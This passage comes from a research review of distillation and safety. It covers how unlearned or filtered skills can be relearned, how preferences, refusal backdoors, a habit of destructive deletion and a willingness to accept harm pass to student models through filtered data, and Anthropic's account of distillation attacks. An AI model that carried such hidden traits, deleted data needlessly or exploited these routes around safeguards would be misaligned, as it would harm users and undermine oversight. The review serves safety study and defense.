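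This evidence comes from students with at most 7 billion parameters. Tang and Yang also did only one training run per setting, and each run updated only small added sets of weights. Their teachers started as copies of the student, so the extra training was almost the only difference between them. Even the method could be harder to pass on from an unrelated teacher.

Real facts may be easier to transfer than random table entries. A student trained on general chemistry can narrow down a missing temperature before it learns the exact value. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.001, reverse KL pushes it toward that answer more than 50 times as strongly.

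## Removing a skill before distillation

A developer who wants to keep a skill out of a student could remove it from the teacher first. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They mainly measured how quickly a student regains the skill when it is trained on the removed material, because anyone can do that to an open-weight model.

### Two students with the same outputs

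Lee and colleagues used Korean as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous skill. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a second model of the same design on the English alone. Unlearning should ideally turn the bilingual model into something like the English-only one.

Two students were then trained to match the English-only model's probabilities on English and Korean text, with forward KL as the loss. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as their teacher.

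Lee and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on Korean documents for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. They repeated this with ten learning rates and used the best result at each point, since an attacker would also look for the best setting. The student that started from the bilingual weights regained Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model.

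A second experiment gave the same result with arithmetic. The aim was to remove multiplication and division from a model with 300 million parameters while keeping addition and subtraction.

The likely explanation is that small changes to a model's weights can hide a skill. Most of the weights that process Korean can stay as they were, and a little fine-tuning makes them useful again. A student with random weights starts with no Korean to recover and learns none from the teacher's outputs. These two students gave almost identical answers but relearned at very different speeds, so a developer can't confirm that a skill is gone by checking a model's answers.

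### Distilling an unlearned teacher

A developer with a dangerous model doesn't usually have a clean one to use as the teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the English-only teacher with the bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. They tried three methods:

- Gradient difference trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse and the remaining text better.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text, and continues normal training on the rest.
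- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations for unwanted text in a random direction and keeps its other activations close to the original.

Maximum entropy raised the model's average loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 per token. At that loss, the correct next token typically gets a probability of about 1 in 240,000, which is close to a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

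Lee and colleagues distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size. The students relearned the removed skill much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model that had never seen the material.

Distillation helped less when the teacher was worse, as with RMU in arithmetic. The original model got 87.5% of additions and subtractions right. After RMU, accuracy fell to 62% on these problems and was still 6.8% on multiplication and division. After maximum entropy, the figures were 80% and 1.3%.

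Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, but from a teacher that could still recognise them. A maximum-entropy teacher gives almost every token the same probability after Korean text, so its soft targets there contain very little information about Korean. Its weights still contain the language, though, and traces may remain in its other outputs. This could be one reason why not every student resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the material.

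The method also needs far fewer labels than data filtering, which requires a decision about every document. Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, and Lee and colleagues labelled about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The student can then train on unlabelled text in both Korean and English, because its targets come from the teacher. Labelling every document accurately is hard. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless, and the developers lost over 8% of their training data.

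### Adding noise to the weights

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper variant called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the unlearned model's weights, and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the weights stay the same, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from random weights. Lee and colleagues often used $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which shrinks every weight to 40% of its value and adds noise at 6% of the usual scale. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then repairs the student.

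Damaging the model more makes the skill slower to relearn, but the repair takes longer. For Korean, resistance to relearning and repair time rose together roughly linearly. For multiplication and division, resistance didn't improve much until $\alpha$ reached about 0.55. Shrinking the weights mattered more than the amount of noise, and could work without any noise.

At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. However, Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much compute as a full training step, so a teacher of the same size as the student would raise the figure to about 80–107%. This makes the saving in compute less certain than the saving in labels.

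Lee and colleagues also compared UNDO with two methods designed to make unlearning last. One searches for weights where small changes have little effect, and the other adds noise to the model's internal activations. Both lost much of their protection after 500 steps of relearning, while UNDO kept more.

### The test on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are safe to publish, but a model that answers them well has probably also learned more dangerous material. Lee and colleagues used the biology and cybersecurity parts to test UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google with about 2 billion parameters.

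The experiments used maximum entropy or RMU to unlearn the hazardous material, then applied UNDO with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise. The relearning test varied the training data, the question format and the learning rate, and sometimes perturbed the weights first. UNDO made both unlearning methods more resistant to relearning in both subjects.

But the UNDO models scored 4.88% lower on average on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Other methods reached a similar balance between general knowledge and resistance, so the clear advantage from the Korean and arithmetic experiments disappeared. Stronger damage was not an option, as these MMLU scores after distillation show:

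| $\alpha$ | MMLU |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

With four options per question, 25% is what guessing would give.

Lee and colleagues suggest that they didn't train the students for long enough. They distilled on 300 million tokens, which is 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to pretrain Gemma-2-2B, and they didn't have Google's data. In the smaller experiments, repairing the damage at $\alpha = 0.6$ took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The same percentages for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as they used. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would take much more compute.

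### Filtering the data at a larger scale

Lee and colleagues judged success against a model that had never seen the unwanted material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested on a larger scale how well such models resist relearning. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with material related to biological threats and some without it.

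A language model extracted key terms for the filter from 24,453 documents on the subject. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

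Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. To test what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, and they showed no measurable loss in other abilities.

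O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, but did not change what the filtered models knew about biological threats.

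Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that even a 10,000-step run costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that extra steps add little cost for an attacker who can already run 100, but argue that getting good training data is harder. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

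Filtering also has two limits that more careful filtering wouldn't remove. The first is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning followed by prompts that included the abstract.

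Filtering also doesn't reliably prevent harmful tendencies, such as writing toxic text or trying to comply with a dangerous request. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts. The planning and troubleshooting that a dangerous skill needs would probably survive filtering too.

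### Later tests of filtering

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, but barely changed performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but even the most expensive case used only $47–79 of GPU time.

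In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model needed to predict those papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They also tried active suppression, in which, for every 50 normal training steps, one step made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. For comparison, they also filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, a method from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

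| Tokens needed to catch up | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the larger model's resistance about twentyfold, with little loss in general ability. But document filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, about 1/3,000 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. The two results measure different things, and a model can probably learn to predict medical text better, by picking up its style and vocabulary, long before it can answer hard questions. The unfiltered models that Glarou and Jaggi used as the target were also small, so matching them required less learning.

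Lee and colleagues' best students were about as resistant to relearning as a filtered model, so where a filtered model can relearn a skill with little training, such a student probably could too. Neither Maiwald and colleagues nor Glarou and Jaggi tested a distilled student, so their work doesn't replicate Lee and colleagues' main result. The evidence for that result still comes mostly from models with at most 300 million parameters and from 500 steps of relearning.

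### Several teachers that lack the same knowledge

In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) tried distilling from several unlearned teachers at once. Their basic method uses a single teacher, the original model prompted to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. The student is the same model without the prompt, and it learns to match the teacher's highest logits on 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects.

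They then tried two combinations of three teachers. One used three differently worded prompts. The other averaged the logits of a prompted teacher and two models unlearned by further training. In the first two columns below, the scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones:

| | Harry Potter (lower is better) | Other subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 84.3 | 61.5% |
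| One prompted teacher | 4.3 | 78.3 | 61.5% |
| Three prompted teachers | 8.3 | 81.0 | 60.1% |
| One prompted and two unlearned teachers | 7.9 | 58.6 | 45.4% |

Both combinations removed less of the Harry Potter knowledge than the single teacher did. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to conflicting outputs. Three teachers may all refuse to answer but start their refusals with different words, so averaging their outputs blurs the student's target. In the mixed combination, one of the unlearned models had also lost much of its general knowledge, and the student's MMLU score also fell.

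The DUET student also starts from the original model's weights. It withstood a prompt designed to cancel its instructions, but Lee and colleagues' first experiment suggests that fine-tuning would quickly restore the knowledge.

### Two teachers that lack different skills

All the teachers in DUET had to forget the same books. The outcome could be very different if each teacher lacked a different skill. Suppose that teacher A has lost Korean but can multiply, and teacher B has lost multiplication but can write Korean. A student could learn multiplication from A and Korean from B, and so gain both skills even though each teacher's developer had removed one.

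More generally, let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the sets of skills that the developers removed from the two teachers. The only removed skills that neither teacher can pass on are those in

$$R_A \cap R_B$$

In this example, that set is empty. Each developer could run a perfect relearning test on its own model and still learn nothing about what the other teacher can supply.

Whether the student actually learns Korean depends on how its developer combines the teachers. If every prompt goes to the teacher that handles it best, as with merged specialists, Korean prompts go to B and A's unlearning has no effect on them. If the developer combines both teachers' probabilities on every prompt, the way A lost Korean matters. Imagine a Korean sentence with four possible next tokens, where B gives the right one 0.90 and the others 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02:

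| How A lost Korean | A's probability for the right token | Average of A and B | Geometric mean of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, which spreads probability evenly | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Gradient difference, which pushes the right token down | 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.03 |

The averages are ordinary ones. The geometric mean applies when the developer picks a teacher at random each time, as Reflection did for Beam.

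In three of the four cases, the right token is still the most likely one. When A spreads its probability evenly, the geometric mean is B's distribution at a temperature of 2, so running the student at a temperature of 0.5 recovers B's probabilities. The right token is nearly ruled out only when a teacher gives it a very low probability and the teachers are combined with the geometric mean.

The methods that work best for combining partial knowledge would also be best at undoing the removal. With classifiers that cover different classes, students learned most when developers gave more weight to the teacher with the more confident prediction. A maximum-entropy teacher's predictions are as uncertain as possible on the skill it has lost, so such a method would give more weight to the other teacher, and the student would learn the skill from that one.

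No one appears to have published a test of whether a student language model can learn a skill from one teacher after it has been removed from another, although someone may have studied this under another name. The closest evidence comes from the image classifiers that Shen and colleagues trained on separate halves of a dataset. Neither teacher had seen the other's classes, which is equivalent to complete removal, and the student learned to recognise classes from both halves. Lee and colleagues' set-ups would suit a direct test, with one teacher that lacks Korean, another that lacks multiplication, and a student that starts from random weights.

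A company that merges its own specialist models might remove dangerous biology knowledge from its conversation model but accidentally leave it in its science model. Removing the knowledge from the base model before training the specialists would be safer, but the company would still have to test each specialist afterwards, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo some safeguards.

Thoroughly removing Korean from A still has some value. If A's weights retain no hidden knowledge of Korean, anyone who starts from A has to teach it the language from scratch, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL would do this poorly. But B can also write Korean text for A to train on. Similarly, a teacher that still has a dangerous skill could supply some of the training data that O'Brien and colleagues expect to be hard to get.

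## Students that learn what their training data does not show

A developer can filter the teacher's answers, rather than remove a skill from the teacher, so that the student never trains on anything about the unwanted subject. Filtering takes less compute than unlearning or retraining, but it works only if answers about one subject carry no information about another. Soft targets can carry such information, as Hinton's experiment with a digit missing from the transfer set showed, and so can plain text.

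### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, called it subliminal learning, and published their work in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main experiment. The teacher is a language model whose prompt tells it to love owls. It writes sequences of numbers, a filter discards anything that refers to the preference, and a copy of the original model trains on the rest. This copy, the student, then also prefers owls.

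Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with cats and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1% of 2,000 answers. The rate was 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the increase.

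In a second comparison, the effect also varied with the teacher's prompts: the student chose cats 90.8% of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were random gibberish, and 34.3% when they were medical questions. Limiting the transfer set to one narrow subject therefore weakened the effect but didn't stop it.

Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model. This suggests that the numbers the student trains on don't contain a hint that any reader could decode, since other models should then pick it up as well.

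### Learning digits from noise

A small image classifier shows the same effect without any language. It has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns MNIST digits through the ten digit outputs, but its extra outputs change too because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts from the teacher's original random weights and trains only to match the three extra outputs on images of random noise, so its training data contains no digits, labels or digit probabilities.

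Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students classified an average of 55.3% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues used a smaller network, and the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it didn't. Training only the hidden layers still gave 73.1%, while training only the layer that produces the extra outputs left the student at chance. The student therefore learned about digits through the hidden layers.

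### Why a shared start matters

Write $\theta_0$ for the weights from which teacher and student both start, and $\Delta_T$ for a small change that the teacher's training makes to them. Put all the outputs that the student has to match into one list, $f(\theta)$, and let $J$ be the derivative of that list with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's training then changes these outputs by

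$$f(\theta_0 + \Delta_T) - f(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta_T$$

The student takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate $\eta$, on half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. This changes its weights by

$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

The inner product of the two changes shows whether they point in a similar direction:

$$\Delta_T^\top \Delta_S \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

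A squared length can't be negative, so for small steps the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the developer chooses. If the teacher's change was one step of gradient descent on some task, the student's loss on that task can't rise, to the same approximation.

Suppose the teacher's training changes a model's two weights by 0.03 and −0.01. If the output on a noise image has derivatives 1 and 2 with respect to those weights, it changes by 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student changes its weights by 0.001 and 0.002. The inner product of the teacher's and student's weight changes is 0.00001, which is positive but tiny, and the student's second weight has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's.

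So the derivation doesn't prove that every ability passes to the student. An ability that depended mostly on the second weight would get worse. The inner product can also be zero, if the teacher's training didn't change the outputs the student has to match. The result also covers only one small step, whereas real teachers and students take thousands, and $J$ changes during training.

If the student and teacher start from different weights, the guarantee does not hold even for a single step. Most of the gap between their outputs then comes from the difference in starting weights, and the student's $J$ differs from the teacher's, so the inner product can have either sign.

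Kitkana and Arora found that the student's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that improves digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, meaning the two directions were nearly perpendicular. When they removed the helpful part from each update that had one, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the weak alignment causes the learning.

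Li and colleagues extend the derivation to many steps and find a term that still can't be negative. Their explanation also assumes that the remaining terms average out like noise. The measurements fit this assumption, but the mathematics doesn't prove it.

### How a prompt becomes a preference

In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference comes from its prompt, so its weights don't change. Blank and colleagues found that such a prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Adding a vector has the same effect as changing a bias, so the derivation can treat the prompted teacher as a model with slightly different weights.

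They calculated the vector from the average difference in activations between prompts with and without the preference. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations but left the prompt in place, students trained on the teacher's numbers learned almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, students did learn the preference from its numbers. Training had also produced a similar vector in the student, and undoing the shift along it removed over half of the preference.

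The steering vector's effect on the model also predicts which preferences students learn. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For four of them, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector never made the model choose the animal, and the students didn't learn the preference.

A vector for the same preference has different side effects in different models, which would explain why training on the numbers doesn't pass the preference to an unrelated student. Steering Qwen with its own vector made it better at predicting the numbers that a Qwen teacher had written, but steering another model, OLMo, with its own vector for the same preference made it worse.

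Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only when they trained a small set of added weights and used an optimiser that scales each weight's update separately. Plain gradient descent failed because a few very large gradients outweighed the useful part. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent and shows only that the inner product isn't negative, so it can't by itself explain why the effect is strong in language models.

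### Memorised facts in soft targets

A single memorised fact might be harder to pass on indirectly than a trait such as a preference for cats, which affects many answers. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) tested this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, using facts that have no pattern to learn.

Their teacher was a version of the language model GPT-2 that memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. Students with the same architecture trained on the teacher's soft targets for some of these sequences, at a temperature of 20, and took a test on the others:

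| Share of sequences in the student's training | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other sequences | 21.3% | 52.4% | 65.2% |

Guessing gets about 0.1%. The labels were random, so the students could have learned the missing ones only from the teacher's probabilities.

A linear classifier with two classes shows how a student can learn labels that are missing from its training data. The classifier's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, so each teacher logit in the training data gives an equation whose unknowns are the teacher's weights. With as many independent equations as weights, the student can solve for all the weights and then reproduce everything the teacher memorised. In one experiment with 1,600 weights, the teacher memorised about 2,000 random labels. A student trained on the teacher's logits for 80% of these examples labelled at least 99% of the rest correctly.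 The student doesn't need to start from the teacher's weights, because the equations have only one solution.

An ordinary label contains much less information than a soft target, because it shows only which side of a boundary an example is on. A very low temperature makes soft targets nearly the same as ordinary labels, which removes the leak.

Behrens and Zdeborová also removed all the inputs of one class, as Hinton and colleagues had done with the 3s. The student could still recognise the class to some extent, unless they also deleted that class's probabilities from the soft targets of the other examples. Deleting the smallest probabilities in every soft target also reduced the leak. An interface that shows only the top few probabilities should therefore leak fewer memorised facts than full access.

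In these experiments, the missing examples looked just like the ones in the transfer set. A developer who removes a whole subject also removes the questions that resemble the missing facts, so the results don't show that a model's soft targets on cooking reveal what it has memorised about chemistry.

### Benchmark knowledge and hidden triggers

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared two things a teacher might pass on unnoticed: knowledge from a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a refusal backdoor, which makes a model refuse harmless requests whenever the prompt contains a certain trigger.

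They trained teachers on questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science), or trained them to refuse when they saw the trigger. The transfer set was either 3,000 number sequences or 3,000 everyday questions from a collection called Dolly. Students learned from the teacher's text or from its probabilities. These are the averages over four students from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters:

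| | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 26.3% | 29.4% | 28.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 72.7% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when triggered | 0.8% | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

A higher score after distillation doesn't prove that the student learned anything from the teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) replaced the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information. Across image, audio and language tasks, this control frequently improved accuracy more than real distillation did. When students did learn from the teacher, they copied its wrong answers disproportionately.

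Mansurov and colleagues ran a control for one student, Qwen3-0.6B, using a teacher that had not trained on the GPQA benchmark. After training on number sequences as text, this student scored 28.28% on GPQA, compared with 29.80% for the student whose teacher had trained on GPQA. That is a difference of three of the test's 198 questions, and most results come from a single training run. When the training data was text answers to the Dolly questions, the difference was ten questions. These results are weak evidence that facts pass through unrelated data.

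The result for ARC is stronger. Qwen3-0.6B scored 56.3% after training on the ARC teacher's numbers and 47.4% after training on the other teacher's. Because the ARC teacher had trained on a separate set of questions, the gain can't come from memorised test answers. But the student may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions without learning any science.

The Gemma students improved very little on ARC. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the larger student was already close to its limit. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher had no improvement to pass on, since it scored 89.4% before training on ARC and 88.6% after.

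The refusal backdoor hardly transferred through text. A teacher answers normally when the prompt lacks the trigger, so its text contains almost no sign of the backdoor. Training also updated all of these students' weights, and Blank and colleagues saw no subliminal learning with that method, so the backdoor might transfer more readily with another.

Training on the teacher's probabilities for the Dolly questions transferred the triggered refusals much more often, with a rate of 85.5% for one student. That trigger consisted of common words such as "name" and "many", chosen because they appear often in the transfer set. The average rate of triggered refusals fell from 57.5% with common words to 21.5% with a made-up word. Training also used the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at every position, far more than the 20 that some interfaces reportedly expose.

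### A habit of deleting things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a habit with more serious consequences, that of deleting things. They trained a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion, such as writing a report. A filter discarded every plan that contained words such as "delete", "remove" or "wipe" or named a destructive tool. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

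The test had 100 tasks in which deletion was possible but unnecessary, such as dealing with a suspicious file. In one version, the model wrote a single plan, which was not executed. In another, it could look things up first, and its actions took effect. Some control students learned from a teacher trained on random tasks. Others learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks, but with a reversible action in place of every deletion.

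| | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Something destroyed by the end, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The student of the deletion teacher is 34.3 percentage points above the original model in the single-plan test. Part of this gap arises because short plans teach a model to choose one action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive. The random-task student also got worse for this reason. With several turns, this effect mostly disappears, but the student of the deletion teacher is still 20.0 points above the student of the reversible-action teacher. That gap is the better estimate of how much of the habit passed from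 teacher to student.

Results varied widely between training runs. In three runs of the single-plan test, the student's rate was 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Students seldom deleted anything when the prompt explicitly forbade it. In another experiment, a teacher that deleted things only after a trigger phrase did not pass this behavior on through text, much as with the refusal backdoor.

Better filtering didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of deletion, and it removed one of the 1,200. The average rate in the single-plan test was 35.5% before this check and 41.8% after.

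The filter may pass on part of the habit. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans, and in one run it left plans for only 22 of the 60 tasks. Suppose the teacher suggests deletion whenever a task involves old files. The filter removes most of those plans, so the student gets little practice in handling old files carefully. Every remaining plan is harmless, but the selection still reflects the teacher's habit. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models for which the filter kept most of the plans.

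### Students with a different base model

In the same study, a Qwen student learned from the Llama teacher's plans. It chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of single-plan trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. But one of three runs ended with a lower rate than the original model, and the gain of 9.3 points is smaller than the 15.2 points that a Llama student gained from random tasks. This experiment therefore provides little evidence that the deletion habit itself passed from one model family to the other.

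Tang and Yen (2026) provide better evidence in *Imprinting*. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harming people to reach a goal and the other to avoid that risk. Both versions and the original model answered the same questions in science and other technical subjects. Tang and Yen kept one correct answer per question from each teacher and trained students with different base models on these answers.

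They then tested the students on scenarios in which an AI manager has to choose between its goal and the safety of people. These are the shares of scenarios in which each student avoided the harmful option:

| | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The outer columns differ by 27.7 points for the Qwen student and 23.5 for Granite, a model from IBM. The two teachers differed by 31.4 points, so most of the difference passed to the students. Versions of a Mistral model had less effect as teachers, and almost none on Granite. The choice of teacher made no consistent difference on two tests of refusing harmful requests, so the students had not become more or less safe in every respect.

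These results don't contradict the failures with numbers and noise, because the training data was different. A correct answer to a science question is written in ordinary language, whose wording and emphasis can carry much the same meaning across models. In Tang and Yen's data, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions. Ignoring those positions during training shrank the gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 for the Qwen student. Ignoring the same number of random positions didn't shrink it.

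| | What the student trained on | Result with a different start or base model |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Extra outputs on noise | Accuracy at chance |
| Blank and colleagues | Number sequences | Steering one model made it worse at predicting the other's numbers |
| Dang and colleagues | Filtered plans | 9.3 points above the original model, without a matched control |
| Tang and Yen | Correct answers to questions | Gaps of 23.5 and 27.7 points |

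It therefore seems necessary for the student and teacher to share the same starting point when the data has no meaning related to the trait, and helpful but unnecessary when the data is ordinary text. Tang and Yen's significance tests compare answers to the same scenarios, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. Given the variation that Dang and colleagues found, the experiment would be worth repeating with several runs.

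Paraphrasing the answers doesn't solve the problem either. When Tang and Yen had other models do this, students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the harm-avoiding one. Further safety training that rewarded better answers made the students more careful, but a gap remained between students of the harm-accepting teacher and students of the original.

### What a filter can promise

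Filtering works best for facts. A student that gets only text has little chance of learning a particular quantity if the filter removes every passage that states or implies it. The closest thing to a counterexample is the three-question difference on GPQA. Filtering is less reliable if the student sees the teacher's probabilities, especially for questions similar to the ones the filter removed. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the student only the winning answer, as in PATE, or by deleting the probabilities of the unwanted answers.

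A filter can remove demonstrations of a skill, but it can't guarantee that the student learns none of that skill from the remaining data. In the digit experiment, the student learned an entire skill from training on noise, though only in a small network that shared the teacher's starting weights. No one has shown a language model learning a complex skill, such as planning a chemical synthesis, from unrelated text. Harmless text is more likely to supply the general methods, such as troubleshooting, that a dangerous skill also needs.

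Filtering is least promising for traits, because a filter checks one answer at a time and a trait can be a slight tendency across thousands of harmless answers. The developer also has to test the student's behaviour, and should compare it with that of a student trained in the same way on another teacher's answers. Without that comparison, Dang and colleagues would have attributed the whole effect to the deletion teacher, when part of it came from short plans.

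Merged specialists meet most of the conditions under which traits pass easily from teacher to student. They usually start from the same weights as the student, and they score the student's text with their own probabilities. Tang and Yen found that these scores alone can pass on a teacher's attitude to harm, even when the teacher and student come from different model families. A coding specialist that has picked up a bad habit could therefore pass it on through ordinary coding prompts, even if a separate safety specialist handles every dangerous request.

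## The 2026 dispute over training on Claude's answers

Most of the students described so far learned from teachers that the students' developers owned or could download. In 2026, American companies accused Chinese companies of training students on the answers of closed models without permission. Outsiders can see only the text these models produce, so they need a large number of answers.

### The exchanges Anthropic counted

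Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, doesn't sell access to them in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| | Exchanges | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against set criteria, rewording politically sensitive queries to suit censorship |
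| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in tasks with many steps, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in tasks with many steps |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%, but DeepSeek's exchanges may each have been more useful. In some, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which lets a developer use Claude as the reward in reinforcement learning. In others, it asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model worked solutions to imitate. Anthropic says Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase.

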